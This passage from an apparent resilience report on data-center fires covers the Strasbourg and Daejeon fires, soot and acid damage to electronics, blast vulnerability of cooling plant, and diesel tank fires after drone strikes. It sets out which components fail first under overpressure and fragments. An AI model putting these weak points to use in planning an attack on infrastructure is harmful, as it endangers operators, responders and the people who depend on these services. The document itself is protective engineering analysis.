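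In Strasbourg, firefighters saw the front of the burning building deform and feared it would collapse. They could not go inside to put out the last fires, and BEA-RI's investigators could not enter the next day, although the internal structure had been treated to remain standing for an hour in a fire.

### Strasbourg and Daejeon

Two peacetime fires show what fire, smoke and the response to them can do to a data center without an explosion. Both buildings had several storeys, so they are a better guide to smoke and recovery than to how fire would spread across a single-storey hall.

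The Strasbourg building, SBG2, had a footprint of 500 square metres, according to w.media's *What was the Possible Cause of the OVHcloud Data Centre Fire* (2022). It had six levels, a steel frame with precast concrete walls, and timber floors with a fire-resistant coating. At 00:35 on 10 March 2021, fires broke out almost simultaneously in a UPS unit and in its lead-acid batteries in another room. Technicians had recently worked on the unit, and a sensor had recorded unusual humidity beside it, but BEA-RI could not determine the cause.

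Smoke detectors on every floor went off within 15 minutes. The first floor was on fire after about an hour, and the whole building was burning by 02:00. Firefighters arrived at 00:59 but could not safely use large amounts of water while the power was on. The site had no easily accessible main switch, and BEA-RI estimates that it was electrically safe only from about 02:30. The site also had no sprinklers, and its single hydrant supplied less than 60 cubic metres an hour. A fireboat with far more powerful pumps arrived at about 03:00. TechRadar's *Remember the OVHcloud data center fire?* says the fire brigade's report described two inner courtyards as "fire chimneys".

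The fire destroyed four of the 12 rooms in a neighbouring building, SBG1. Another neighbouring building, SBG3, was damaged less behind a wall rated to resist fire for two hours, even though people had left some of its fire doors open as they evacuated. At the worst point, about 3.6 million websites were unavailable. Data Center Dynamics reported that all four data centers on the site were out of action until the following week.

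The fire in Daejeon, at the main center of South Korea's National Information Resources Service, began on 26 September 2025 while contractors were moving lithium-ion batteries away from the servers. A state audit found that the contractors had not fully cut the power to the battery racks or properly insulated the cable ends, and the auditors presume that sparks between two racks started the fire (Financial News, *BAI*, 2026). The fire probably started in a fifth-floor server room, as the official account states, since that room burned out. Talib places the start in the basement, where the batteries were being taken.

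According to the official timeline in *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), by 국가인공지능전략위원회, South Korea's national AI strategy committee, the fire started at about 20:15, and it took nearly three hours to cut the power to the burning room. Firefighters fully extinguished the fire at 18:00 the next day. Early figures in Asia News Network's *South Korean government struggles to restore services after data centre blaze* put the direct damage at 96 of 647 systems, but staff had to shut down the entire center. The final count of stopped systems was 709.

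The center's staff asked firefighters not to use water. Crews used gas because large amounts of water could have damaged the data, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Occurred While Power Was Being Cut Off for Battery Replacement*. Civil servants still lost the 858 terabytes on their shared G-Drive, which had no off-site copy.

| | Strasbourg, 2021 | Daejeon, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Electrical failure in a UPS and its lead-acid batteries; underlying cause unknown | Presumed sparks while contractors moved live lithium-ion batteries |
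| Area burnt | All six levels of a building covering 500 m² of ground, and four rooms next door | One server room on the fifth floor |
| Duration | About 9½ hours | About 22 hours |
| Systems lost | 3.6 million websites unavailable at the worst point | 709 government systems stopped, 96 of them directly damaged on an early count |
| Recovery | Rest of the site out until at least the following week; SBG2 destroyed | 49 days for 693 systems, 95 days for all |

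Much of the delay in Daejeon came from how staff organised the recovery. Financial News reports that they began with the worst-damaged rooms and had set no target times for the most important systems. Twelve of the 58 highest-priority systems took more than three weeks to restore. The center had estimated its losses at 59.7 billion won, but the auditors' total was 351.1 billion (about $260 million), including costs to society, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026).

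### Soot, acid and water on electronics

Soot contains carbon, which conducts electricity. The particles often carry a charge, so they gather on live metal and can bridge the gap between two conductors. NRC's *Results and Insights on the Impact of Smoke on Digital Instrumentation* describes tests in which Sandia National Laboratories filled a chamber with smoke from burning cable. Whiskers of soot appeared within minutes between two metal plates at 500 volts, and after 12 minutes a thick bridge of soot short-circuited the plates. Most circuits on a server board run at only a few volts and attract less soot, but their contacts are much closer together.

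Small amounts of smoke can disrupt computers. In another Sandia test, data links in an experimental reactor-safety system began to fail an hour after 2.4 grams of cable had burned in a chamber of one cubic metre. In a hall of 180,000 cubic metres, the equivalent is about 440 kilograms of cable, assuming the smoke spreads evenly and none escapes. In a real fire, the smoke would be much thicker near the flames, and some would leave through the roof. Switches, relays and meters, which are simpler, kept working after cabinet fires of up to nearly 1 megawatt, so switchgear might survive smoke that stops the servers.

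Burning PVC, a common cable insulation, gives off hydrogen chloride, which forms an acid with moisture. Much of the hydrogen chloride travels on soot and settles with it. The damage continues after the fire is out. According to NRC's literature review, corrosion several days after a one-hour exposure can be several times its initial level. Smoke can also make equipment fail quickly, as it did within six hours after a fire at a telephone exchange in Hinsdale, Illinois.

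Water makes soot damage worse. An electronic counter survived one of the cabinet fires with soot inside it but blew a fuse when Sandia ran it in air at 95 per cent humidity. It worked again after technicians cleaned two spots. Sprinklers and hoses wet equipment directly, and the dirty water runs through cable openings and under raised floors. Fire-suppression water also damaged Amazon's data centers in the Gulf.

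Withholding water is also risky because a small fire may grow. A sprinkler opens only when it gets hot, so a working system normally wets only the area near the fire. Sprinklers have another advantage in data centers, according to BEA-RI, because they can start before the power is off without exposing firefighters to electric shock.

### How the cooling system affects smoke damage

Direct free cooling, which passes outside air over the servers, exposes them to smoke from outside more than other cooling methods do. A fire in a neighbouring hall or a burning fuel tank can leave soot on servers in a building that was not hit. Soot is therefore a particular concern at sites such as Yandex's, which use this method. In Strasbourg, the openings that let in cooling air also helped smoke spread through SBG2.

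Filters only partly protect against smoke. Lenovo recommends filters of grade MERV 11, or preferably MERV 13, for air entering a data center. A MERV 13 filter is required to catch only about half of the particles between 0.3 and 1 micrometre across, a range that includes much smoke, and it does not stop acid gases. Thick smoke also clogs filters quickly, as happened repeatedly in German full-scale fire tests even though the researchers had planned for it. Shutting the intakes keeps the smoke out, but the servers then overheat unless they have another source of cooling.

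Systems that recirculate indoor air take in much less air from outside, so they protect a hall well from smoke next door as long as the walls and roof are sound. If the fire is inside, the same fans can blow smoke through every rack.

Liquid cooling reduces smoke exposure further because sealed pipes carry away most of the heat. Many liquid-cooled servers still use fans for memory, power supplies and other parts, so some smoke gets in. Complete protection would require a sealed cabinet with its own cooling, which the NRC considered for nuclear plants. Such a cabinet costs more, and its contents overheat if the cooling fails.

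### Cleaning and reusing servers

Restoration firms decide what to save mainly by measuring how much chloride has settled on the boards. One guideline from the American telecommunications industry, which NRC reproduces, recommends cleaning above 31 micrograms per square centimetre and replacement above 93. Two European guidelines recommend cleaning from about 10. A kilogram or so of PVC cable covering could release 250 grams of chloride, enough to bring about 800 square metres of surface to the 31-microgram level if it settled evenly.

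The first steps are to switch off the power, clear the smoke and dry the air. For the cleaning that follows, detergent and water work better than solvents such as Freon, because water dissolves the salts that acid leaves on metal. In a Swedish comparison of three methods, a six-step process that included brushing the circuit boards and cleaning them with ultrasound worked best, and a high-pressure spray of alcohol and water worked worst. NRC cites claims that a quick response can save 80 to 85 per cent of the cost of replacement.

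The evidence is less encouraging for complex systems. The reactor-safety computers never worked quite as well after their first exposure to smoke, although the Freon-like solvent Sandia used to clean them may explain the lasting faults. NRC's literature review found no validated and widely applicable way to ensure that equipment will survive smoke. Most of these tests date from the 1990s or earlier. Modern AI servers could be harder to clean because they have dense boards and metal cooling plates covering the chips.

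In the recent Daejeon fire, workers finished removing dust from an entire server room beside the burned one nine days after the fire began, and its power came back after 15 days. By day 21 they had also cleaned eight storage units from another room on the same floor. Equipment exposed to dust or light smoke can evidently return to use, but the timeline does not include how often it failed later.

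### Protective measures and their limits

Fire compartments limit how much of a hall one fire can destroy. In German cities, a 10-foot (3-metre) gap between two brick buildings had about a 50 per cent chance of stopping a fire in a light or average attack, according to the National Security Resources Board. A fire wall that rose above the roof had about a 90 per cent chance. The wall must still be standing after the explosion, and a sagging roof can pull it over if the two are tied together. To prevent this, designers can give each side its own frame or use connections that release in the heat. Cables, pipes and ducts need fire-resistant seals wherever they cross the wall, and an owner should inspect those seals after a nearby blast even if the wall looks sound. Doors that close automatically would have helped in Strasbourg.

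Mineral-wool insulation does not burn, so fire cannot spread along the roof through it. The cables, plastics and packaging below can still burn, and the insulation does not protect bare steel beams beneath it. Fire-resistant boards or coatings can protect the beams, but a blast may knock that protection off.

Batteries should be kept in separate rooms from servers. In Daejeon they were 60 centimetres apart, and The Asia Business Daily's *Financial Services Restored* describes the partition between the power and server rooms as inadequate. New South Korean rules for public data centers require space between batteries and fire-resistant walls between them and the servers and UPS equipment. BEA-RI recommends giving UPS rooms the same fire resistance as battery rooms, because a stronger battery room would have contained only one of the two fires in Strasbourg. It also suggests using a separate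 building or the ground floor. Talib warns against basements, which trap heat and flammable gas. A separate battery room does not remove the risk from backup batteries inside some AI racks.

Smoke dampers are flaps in air ducts that close when a detector senses smoke. They can keep smoke out of neighbouring rooms, but not if it can pass through broken walls, and a blast may bend the flap or cut its control cable. In a hall with direct free cooling, closing the dampers also stops the cooling, so operators need a plan for shutting down the servers before they overheat.

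A sprinkler system with a supply at each end can keep working after a break if valves isolate the damaged section. The valves have to close quickly, automatically or by hand, or both supplies will drain through the break. The two supplies also need separate pumps and tanks, since a shared water main could fail and stop both. Even then, sprinklers whose pipes have fallen with the roof will get no water.

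Firefighters also need a quick way to make the site electrically safe. BEA-RI recommends that sites have emergency procedures for shutting off the grid supply, generators and batteries, and that staff rehearse them. Operators are often reluctant to cut the power because doing so stops every server on the circuit, so they should agree in advance who has the authority to order it.

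## Damage to cooling plant

Even if a data hall's servers survive an explosion and fire, it may have to shut down because the cooling has failed. The equipment that releases the servers' heat must be outdoors, where blast and fragments can reach it directly.

### From the chip to the outside air

In a liquid-cooled server, each main processor sits under a cold plate, a metal plate with fins and channels through which a pump forces coolant (ASHRAE, *Liquid Cooling Cold Plates*, 2025). ASHRAE is the American society of heating and refrigeration engineers, and many data centers follow its guidelines. The coolant, usually water with about 25 per cent propylene glycol, flows to a coolant distribution unit (CDU), a cabinet of pumps with a heat exchanger. There it passes its heat, without mixing, to a second loop of water that leaves the hall. Such systems can serve racks of more than 200 kilowatts,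 according to *The Anatomy of a Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling System* (Schulz and Ye, 2026).

Air handlers, which are large water-filled coils with fans, also carry heat to the outdoor plant from the server parts that still need air cooling.

There are three main types of outdoor plant. A dry cooler works like a car radiator, with fans that blow outside air across finned tubes. A cooling tower evaporates some of its water, which can cool the rest further than a dry cooler can. A chiller is used when the outside air is too warm for the other two. An air-cooled chiller stands outdoors and has its own finned coils and fans. A water-cooled chiller can stand inside but still needs a tower or dry cooler outside.

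Warmer coolant can make chillers unnecessary. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (2026) reports that cooling towers can provide all the cooling for over 99.5 per cent of the year in every climate zone if water is supplied to the racks at 33 °C, while dry coolers need 49 °C. *Estimating data center water use* (2026) describes a system in which water at 40 to 50 °C circulates between the racks' heat exchanger and an outdoor dry cooler. This system has no compressors that could be damaged, but it depends entirely on the dry cooler's finned coils and fans.

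Owners cannot simply wall in air-cooled equipment such as dry coolers, because a solid enclosure would restrict the airflow or send hot air back into the intakes. If the air passing through a dry cooler warms by 10 °C, removing 10 megawatts takes about 830 cubic metres of air per second. Pumps, CDUs and water-cooled chillers do not need this airflow and can go behind heavy walls.

### Blast, fragments and thin metal

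The most detailed pressure figures for cooling equipment come from Cold War studies of oil refineries. Walker's *Estimating Production and Repair Effort in Blast-Damaged Petroleum Refineries*, a late-1960s study for the US Office of Civil Defense, explains that a cooling tower is light because it needs large openings for air. Its frame carries little beyond its own weight and the wind.

| Overpressure | Damage to a large cooling tower | Capacity left |
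|---|---|---|
| 2–3 kPa | Louvres facing the blast shatter | About 70% |
| 10 kPa | About a quarter of the internal baffles break up | About 50% |
| 24 kPa | The tower collapses | None until rebuilt, apart from emergency spraying |

For a smaller tower, Walker gives a 1 per cent chance of louvre damage at 3.4 kPa and a 99 per cent chance at 6.9 kPa. These pressures are well below the roughly 31 kPa for the Japanese steel frames, but not far below the 8.9 kPa that bent the pre-engineered building at Dugway.

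Walker classed heat exchangers and pumps as relatively invulnerable. According to Xplosion, an unsigned online table, heat exchangers shift and break their pipes at about 52 kPa and pumps at about 83 kPa. Its figures for towers are very close to Walker's, so both probably draw on the same old data, and the table adds little independent support.

At 10 kPa, the towers in Walker's refineries kept half their capacity, but every refinery shut down, mainly because control-room roofs had fallen on the instruments. *Minimizing Damage to Refineries from Nuclear Attack, Natural and Other Disasters* (Stephens, 1970) also lists control houses, switchgear houses, exposed piping and cooling equipment among a refinery's weakest parts. A data center that keeps its pump controls in a light shed may have the same problem. ABS Group warns that indoor overhead ventilation equipment can come loose below 7 kPa.

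These pressures assume a long nuclear blast and equipment of the period. The towers were built of redwood and asbestos, while modern ones often use plastic, steel or fibreglass. For a warhead's much shorter blast, the louvre figures may still be a fair guide, but the collapse figure probably overstates the damage. Neither set of figures covers modern dry coolers, so the following discussion of their fins and fans is based on their construction rather than on tests.

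The fins in a typical cooler are aluminium sheets 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres thick. A modest pressure can fold them flat, which blocks the airflow without causing a leak. The tubes behind them often have walls under half a millimetre thick, thinner than the hall's steel cladding, so a small fragment that would barely mark a column can drain the coil. A blast can also bend fan blades or spin them too fast. The American military manual *TM-5-855-4* therefore requires cooling towers at protected sites to withstand fan overspeed, and generally calls for cylindrical towers of reinforced concrete.

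Steel water pipes are much stronger than coils. Blast is more likely to break them by moving the equipment or supports they are attached to, because a joint tears when one side shifts and the other does not. Flexible connectors can absorb some of that movement, but rubber ones are more vulnerable to fragments and fire than steel pipes.

### How long stored water lasts

Ride-through time is how long the servers can run after their cooling fails. If the pumps keep working, it depends mainly on how much water is in the system:

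t = m × c × ΔT / P

Here m is the mass of water, c is the heat needed to warm a kilogram of water by 1 °C (about 4,190 joules), ΔT is the permitted temperature rise and P is the servers' heat output in watts. For a 10-megawatt hall with 100 cubic metres of water and a permitted rise of 10 °C, t is 100,000 × 4,190 × 10 / 10,000,000, or 419 seconds (about 7 minutes). The same water would last 41 seconds in one of the 103-megawatt buildings at Abilene, where a 7-minute reserve would need more than 1,000 cubic metres.

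A seven-minute reserve of stored water is nearly enough for undamaged chillers to recover from a power cut. ACHR News' *The Heat Is On but the CRACs Are Off* describes a simulation in which generators supplied power after 10 seconds, but water at its normal temperature reached the air conditioners only after 8 minutes 30 seconds. Some chillers were running much earlier, which would make the stored water last longer. Chillers with holes in their coils will not restart, so the stored water only gives operators time to save work and shut down in an orderly way.

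Undamaged chillers can also shut down if the water returning to them is too warm. *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling* (Wild, 2026) reports that this happened in Sydney, where restarted chillers built up too much pressure and tripped again within minutes. Wild's firm, Cundall, simulated a total power failure at a data center with liquid cooling. Without stored water or backup power for the cooling equipment, temperatures passed ASHRAE's limits within seconds. Backup power for pumps and fans helped somewhat, and a tank of chilled water helped most. Cundall sells this kind of analysis, but its predicted tank temperatures were within 0.2 °C of those measured in a live test.

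### Why liquid-cooled racks stop sooner

The formula applies only while water reaches the servers. When the pumps stop, heat from each chip can warm only the metal and coolant immediately around it, no matter how full the outside tank is.

Suppose a 1,000-watt chip has half a kilogram of copper and 50 grams of coolant on top of it. Together they absorb about 400 joules per degree, so they warm by 2.5 °C a second and use up a 20 °C margin in 8 seconds. The silicon is much lighter and can heat even faster.

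Published times from loss of cooling to slowdown or shutdown vary with the power of the chips. *Failure Analysis of Direct Liquid Cooling System in Data Centers* (2018) found that a cooling failure could shut down a data center in less than a minute. ASHRAE's *Data Center Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Resiliency*, a 2025 call for research proposals, cites measurements in which fully loaded liquid-cooled servers, rated at no more than 160 watts, slowed down to prevent overheating after about 30 seconds. Air-cooled servers had thermal time constants of 5 to 10 minutes. Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection* gives a time of under a second for a high-power chip. Vertiv sells backup power equipment, and its figure is probably a worst case, but a few seconds is plausible for current AI chips.

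The chips normally slow down or switch off before they are damaged, so computing time is lost first. Vertiv says memory, power regulators and storage may lack the same protection. ASHRAE says nobody has published data on how fast the liquid temperature can safely rise after a failure. It also says chillers and pumps typically have no battery backup, so the pumps stop in a power cut while the servers keep producing heat.

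### From sudden failure to partial capacity

An owner can arrange the plant so that damage to one part leaves the rest running. For example, if six dry coolers of 2 megawatts each serve a 10-megawatt hall, the hall can lose one and still run at full power. If it loses three, 6 megawatts of cooling remain, and the 100 cubic metres of water can absorb the other 4 megawatts for about 17 minutes. If the servers cut their power to 6 megawatts within that time, the hall can keep running at that level.

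Leaks from damaged coolers must not drain the intact ones. A 10-megawatt loop whose water warms by 10 °C carries about 240 litres a second, so a severed main that spilled the full flow would empty 100 cubic metres in the same 7 minutes, and the pumps would lose pressure and draw in air much earlier. Pressure and moisture sensors can locate the break, and powered valves on both sides can isolate it. The valves should close quickly but not instantly. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026) warns that sudden valve movements in a shared loop cause pressure surges that can overstress the pipes.

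Separate pipe routes into the building let water bypass a closed section. At rack level, Data Center Post recommends valves that isolate a rack or line without stopping the whole loop, and tests of how CDUs behave when sensors fail or give false alarms. Schneider Electric's *Liquid cooling failures in AI data centers* (2026) notes that a leak can trigger a protective shutdown. The tests matter here because an explosion might shake a sensor loose and trigger a shutdown in a rack that has no leak.

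Load reduction has to be automatic. According to DatacenterDynamics' *ASHRAE publishes liquid cooling guidelines as chip power moves into uncharted territory*, ASHRAE's 2024 guidance recommends moving work elsewhere before the servers start to slow down. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) considers this too slow to protect the chips. It calculates that a 5-kilowatt, 25-kilogram unit in orbit would warm by 0.4 °C a second without coolant, and calls for the hardware to cut the power within seconds. Servers on the ground heat up in the same way. Moving work is realistic while the pumps are running and the tank is full, but a rack without flow needs its own cut-off. ASME, the American mechanical engineers' society, describes a compromise in which designers enlarge the server loop's pipes or add a small tank to it.

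Spare cooling units help only if the same event does not disable them too. In November 2025 a cooling failure at a CyrusOne data center in Illinois halted the markets of the exchange operator CME for more than 10 hours. CyrusOne said that staff and contractors had not drained the cooling towers properly before freezing weather (Bloomberg, *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says*, 2025). The site had "N+2" cooling, meaning two more units than it needed, according to the headline of de Wet's *'N+2' data centre cooling outage causes chaos in futures market* (2025). Data Center Frontier's *2025 Data Center Failures* concludes that spare chillers offer limited protection if they share controls, power feeds or headers, the large pipes that collect water from several units.

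Brookhaven National Laboratory (2025) had a similar failure without any storm or attack. A fault in one uninterruptible power supply shut down all three sets of chillers and water pumps, and staff had to switch off computers to reduce the heat.

Coolers in one yard also share the risk of an explosion, because the same blast and fragments may hit them all. Splitting them between yards on different sides of a hall, each with its own power, controls and pipe route, makes a total loss less likely. Fragment walls between groups of coolers also reduce this risk, if they leave enough room for air. Separate yards need more land and pipework, and smoke from a fire may still reach both.

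### Quick and slow repairs

A crew with spares on site can often replace a fan or motor within hours once the area is safe. They can also comb bent fins straight. A punctured coil takes longer to replace, but the crew can close its valves and keep the other coils running at reduced capacity.

A damaged chiller is hard to repair. A hole in its refrigerant circuit lets the gas out and moisture in, so technicians must mend the circuit, dry it, remove the air and refill it with refrigerant before they can restart the machine. Control systems can also be slow to restore, because a replacement cabinet needs the right software and technicians must check each sensor and valve.

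A damaged server loop still needs treatment and testing after the pipe is welded. According to ASHRAE's bulletin of May 2026, summarised in StorageReview's *ASHRAE TC 9.9 Flags Four Ways Direct-to-Chip Cooling Loops Go Wrong*, welding and grinding strip the protective film from stainless steel. Unless workers restore it, iron particles enter the coolant and clog the narrow channels in the cold plates. Trapped air reduces cooling and may cause trouble only weeks later, when the loop reaches its full working temperature. The bulletin calls for laboratory tests of the coolant after filling and after any large top-up. The CDU gives the server loop some protection, because dirt that enters a broken pipe in the yard stays in the outdoor loop as long as the heat exchanger is sound.

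For major equipment, the wait for a replacement may exceed the repair time. Linesight's *Supply chain* (2026), a construction consultancy's market survey, gives these delivery times:

| Equipment | Region | Delivery time |
|---|---|---|
| Chillers, air handlers and cooling towers | Worldwide, 2026 | About 20–43 weeks |
| Most mechanical equipment | United States and Canada, early 2026 | About 26–40 weeks |
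| Air handlers | United States and Canada, from 2025 | About 24 weeks |
| Air handlers | Asia-Pacific and the Gulf, early 2026 | About 21–22 weeks |
| Prefabricated cooling modules | United States and Canada, from 2025 | About 38 weeks |

The figures for Asia-Pacific and the Gulf come from a separate Linesight edition. These times exclude clearing wreckage and testing the new plant, and a war could lengthen them.

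Some owners can get equipment much sooner. CFM Distributors' *Factory Lead Times* (2026) notes that some air-cooled chillers may be available from stock within days. Dey reported for Reuters that CyrusOne said it had added backup cooling in Illinois within days of the failure. Trane (2026) rents out air-cooled chillers of up to 2 megawatts. Five could in principle cool a 10-megawatt hall if the site has power, pipe connections and space for them. An Abilene building would need more than 50.

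## Damage to fuel storage

Cooling equipment that survives an attack still needs electricity. If the grid is down, it depends on backup generators, and diesel leaking from a small hole in one of their tanks can burn for hours.

### What a campus stores

Many generators stand on a steel fuel tank, known as a belly tank. NDEE, Nebraska's environmental agency, describes this arrangement in a permit for an existing data center. Other sites keep diesel in larger bulk tanks and pump it to day tanks, which hold a few hours' supply next to the engines.

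A 2.5-megawatt generator burns roughly 650 litres an hour at full load, or about 16,000 litres a day. Rives and Bennett (2026) report that Amazon Web Services and Duke Energy applied to run a combined 649 diesel generators at a 21-building AI campus in North Carolina. If each were a 2.5-megawatt unit with a day's fuel, the campus would hold about 10 million litres. An oil depot may keep half that amount in a single tank, whereas belly tanks would divide the campus's fuel into hundreds of small lots.

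Air permits are a poor guide to how much fuel a site stores because they usually limit how much its engines burn. For example, a draft permit from Georgia's Environmental Protection Division (EPD) caps one site's diesel use at 927,643 gallons (3.5 million litres) in any twelve months, enough to run 100 generators of the size above for about 54 hours each. An insurer has to ask for the tank records to find out how much fuel is on site.

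Some campuses also burn natural gas. ALL4 (2026), an environmental consultancy, lists gas turbines among the emission sources at data centers. The gas normally arrives by pipeline, so the site stores little of it. A 100-megawatt turbine plant uses about 6 kilograms of gas a second. A severed supply pipe could feed a jet of flame until someone closed a valve upstream. The fire would then die down quickly, while a diesel fire can continue until the fuel runs out or firefighters smother it.

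### From a hole to a spreading fire

Fuel tanks have steel walls a few millimetres thick, which warhead fragments can pierce. A fragment that enters below the fuel level also sends a pressure pulse through the liquid, which can split a seam. Blast alone may buckle a nearly empty tank, or shift it and tear its pipes. A full tank resists blast better because it is heavier and the liquid supports its walls. Many belly tanks have a second wall to catch leaks from corrosion, but a fragment may go through both.

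The leak rate depends on the size of the hole and the height of fuel above it:

leak rate = 0.6 × A × √(2 × g × h)

where A is the area of the hole, g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the height of the fuel surface above the hole. A hole 20 millimetres across and 1 metre below the surface lets out about 50 litres a minute. If the fuel catches fire on flat ground, the pool spreads until it burns as fast as the leak feeds it, which for this hole is at about 16 square metres.

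The flames heat neighbouring tanks. Fuel inside a tank cools the wall it touches, but the steel above the liquid can soften. The fuel also warms and gives off vapour, which may burn at the tank's vent. If the vent is blocked or too small, pressure can burst the tank.

Diesel floats on water, so water from fire hoses can carry burning fuel into storm drains and cable trenches. The fire may then reach a generator or a hall well beyond the original flames.

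### Why diesel is harder to light

A liquid's flash point is the lowest temperature at which it gives off enough vapour to catch fire from a flame. It is about −40 °C for petrol, below ordinary air temperature for many crude oils, at least 38 °C for jet fuel, and usually above 52 to 55 °C for diesel. A spark over spilt petrol can therefore start a fire in almost any weather, but a pool of diesel generally has to be warmed first.

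An explosion can make diesel easier to ignite in several ways. It may throw the diesel into the air as a fine mist, which ignites far more easily than a pool. Pipe insulation soaked in diesel acts as a wick. Leftover petrol from a drone could also burn on the diesel long enough to heat it.

Hot surfaces are a particular hazard because diesel ignites without a spark at around 250 °C in laboratory vessels, a slightly lower temperature than petrol. A surface in the open air has to be hotter to ignite it, but the exhaust of a generator under heavy load can reach 500 °C. If an attack also cuts the grid supply, dozens of generators may be running when the fuel leaks.

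Burning diesel gives off about as much heat per kilogram as burning petrol. Water at the bottom of a burning crude oil tank can flash to steam and throw oil over the surroundings, but this seldom happens with diesel. Oil depots have much larger tanks than data centers, so depot fires are better evidence of how fuel can spread a fire than of how often a damaged generator tank would ignite.

### Tank fires in recent conflicts

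In August 2026 drones hit four fuel tanks at an oil complex in Zawiya, Libya, within four days. Libya Security Monitor's *Drone attacks target Zawiyya refinery, power station & water facilities* (2026) describes the first three hits. One drone blew two holes in the wall of a naphtha tank. The naphtha, which is about as flammable as petrol, leaked but did not burn. Another drone set fire to a tank containing 4.5 million litres of petrol, and the tank collapsed. A third pierced the roof of a petrol tank, and crews contained the fire early.

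A drone breached the roof of the fourth tank, which held diesel, and started a fire that crews kept from spreading, according to Libya Security Monitor's *Drone strikes in Zawiyya ease off but unidentified attacks continue* (2026). The naphtha at Zawiya did not burn.

Crews put out the largest Zawiya fire in a little over a day. *Firefighters battle Zawiya refinery blaze after drone attacks* (al-Warfalli and Elumami, 2026) reports that the crews had emptied the adjacent tanks and cooled the others. *Libya's NOC says Zawiya oil fires brought under control* (al-Warfalli, Elumami and Abdallah, 2026) reports that the refinery was undamaged, although part of the depot shut for a time. Guards identified at least one of the weapons as a first-person-view drone, a small type that a pilot steers by video and that usually carries far less explosive than a Shahed.

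A much worse fire began on 18 August 2024 at the Kavkaz depot in Proletarsk, southern Russia, after Russian forces shot down Ukrainian drones. The regional governor, Vasily Golubev, said falling debris had set diesel alight. Two days later at least 20 of the depot's 74 tanks were burning, and the heat kept fire engines at a distance, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia struggles to contain oil depot fire 2 days after drone attack* (2024). Euromaidan Press' *Six-day blaze expands in Rostov oil depot* (2024) cites unconfirmed reports of a second drone attack and of the fire then reaching kerosene tanks on the sixth day.

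Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Oil depot fire in Russia's Rostov region extinguished* (2024) reports that the Proletarsk fire lasted more than two weeks, destroyed dozens of tanks and injured at least 49 firefighters. Russia sent 520 firefighters and four aircraft, but much of the fuel had probably burned away by the time the fire was out.

Iranian attacks in the Gulf caused several tank fires in March 2026. The fire at Kuwait International Airport is probably the most relevant to diesel storage, because jet fuel, like diesel, is fairly hard to ignite. Firefighters needed 58 hours to put it out, even with help from the army, the National Guard and oil-industry crews, according to QNA's *Kuwait Fire Force Extinguishes Blaze at Kuwait International Airport Fuel Tanks*. An attack earlier that month had targeted two tanks at the airport (Argus' *Kuwait reports drone strikes at airport fuel tanks* (2026)).

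Drones damaged at least two crude oil tanks in Fujairah, United Arab Emirates. The tanks caught fire only later, and crews quickly contained the fire, according to Argus' *Fujairah crude tanks damaged in drone strikes* (2026).

| Site | Fuel | Tanks hit | Tanks burned | Duration | What stopped the fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proletarsk, Russia, August 2024 | Diesel, reportedly kerosene later | Unclear | At least 20 by the third day; dozens destroyed in all | Over two weeks | Firefighters, and probably a lack of fuel |
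| Kuwait airport, late March 2026 | Jet fuel | Unclear | Unclear | 58 hours | Fire, military and oil-industry crews |
| Fujairah, UAE, March 2026 | Crude oil | At least 2 | At least 2 | Short | Early containment |
| Zawiya, Libya, August 2026 | Naphtha, petrol and diesel | 4 | 3, of which 1 collapsed | Just over a day for the largest fire | Firefighting crews; nearby tanks emptied or cooled |

Small leaks and short fires attract less press coverage than two-week ones, so cases like these probably overstate the usual damage.

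### Buncefield

The accidental explosion at Buncefield shows how a fuel fire can damage nearby businesses. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board found that petrol began to overflow from a storage tank at about 05:20 on 11 December 2005, probably because the automatic shut-off had failed. Roughly 400 cubic metres had escaped by 06:01, when the vapour exploded. By then the cloud had spread into the car parks of neighbouring offices.

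The fire spread to more than 20 large tanks. The Board later gave the number as 23, while ARIA, a French accident database, lists 21. The fire burned until 15 December, and firefighters used 786,000 litres of foam concentrate and 68 million litres of water to put it out. Fuel and water overflowed the bunds, the walls meant to contain them. Heat then damaged the bunds, and contaminated liquid escaped from the site and reached the groundwater.

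Northgate Information Solutions had its headquarters and a data center next to the depot. Information Age's *Getting back to business after Buncefield* reports that the explosion started several fires in the building and destroyed more than 200 production systems. The backup equipment in the building also failed, according to a company statement in Netcraft's *Oil depot fire knocks web sites offline*. Northgate recovered because a contractor had backup servers elsewhere. By Christmas Day, Northgate had restored all 212 of its internal systems, and it lost only one tape's worth of its 40 terabytes of data.

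After the Buncefield explosion, several hospital trusts that were Northgate customers went back to paper for a week because their patient systems were down (Digital Health's *Paper working after disaster ‘not acceptable’* (2006)). Insurers agreed to pay £30 million for a new Northgate headquarters, according to Estates Gazette's *Northgate wins £30m payout for Buncefield oil explosion* (2006). The UK government counted 92 businesses that had to leave their premises for more than a week, 17 of them permanently, and put the cost to local firms at over £70 million.

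Diesel overflowing on a winter morning would not produce a vapour cloud like Buncefield's. But a petrol depot next door could be more dangerous to a data center than its own generator fuel, so the owner should find out what the neighbours store.

### How far the heat reaches

Suppose a tank leaks 20,000 litres of diesel into a bund 10 metres square, and the whole surface burns. The heat output is

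Q = m × A × H

where m is the mass of fuel that burns per square metre each second, A is the burning area and H is the heat released per kilogram. With typical values for diesel of 0.045 kilograms and 43 megajoules, Q is about 194 megawatts. The fuel is 20 centimetres deep and lasts about an hour.

Part of this heat leaves as radiation. A simple estimate treats the fire as a point that radiates equally in every direction:

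q = f × Q / (4 × π × R²)

Here q is the radiant heat per square metre at distance R from the centre of the fire, and f is the share of heat that leaves as radiation. The table uses 30 per cent, which is cautious because thick smoke hides much of a large diesel flame. The limits come from a French order of September 2005 on industrial hazards and from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

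| Distance from centre | Radiant heat | Published limits |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 21 kW/m² | Above 16, the French threshold for very serious damage to structures other than concrete |
| 20 m | 12 kW/m² | Above 8, the French threshold for serious structural damage and for spread to other tanks or plant |
| 30 m | 5 kW/m² | The EPA's limit for people, which can cause second-degree burns in 40 seconds |
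| 50 m | 1.8 kW/m² | Below 3, the French threshold for lasting injury |

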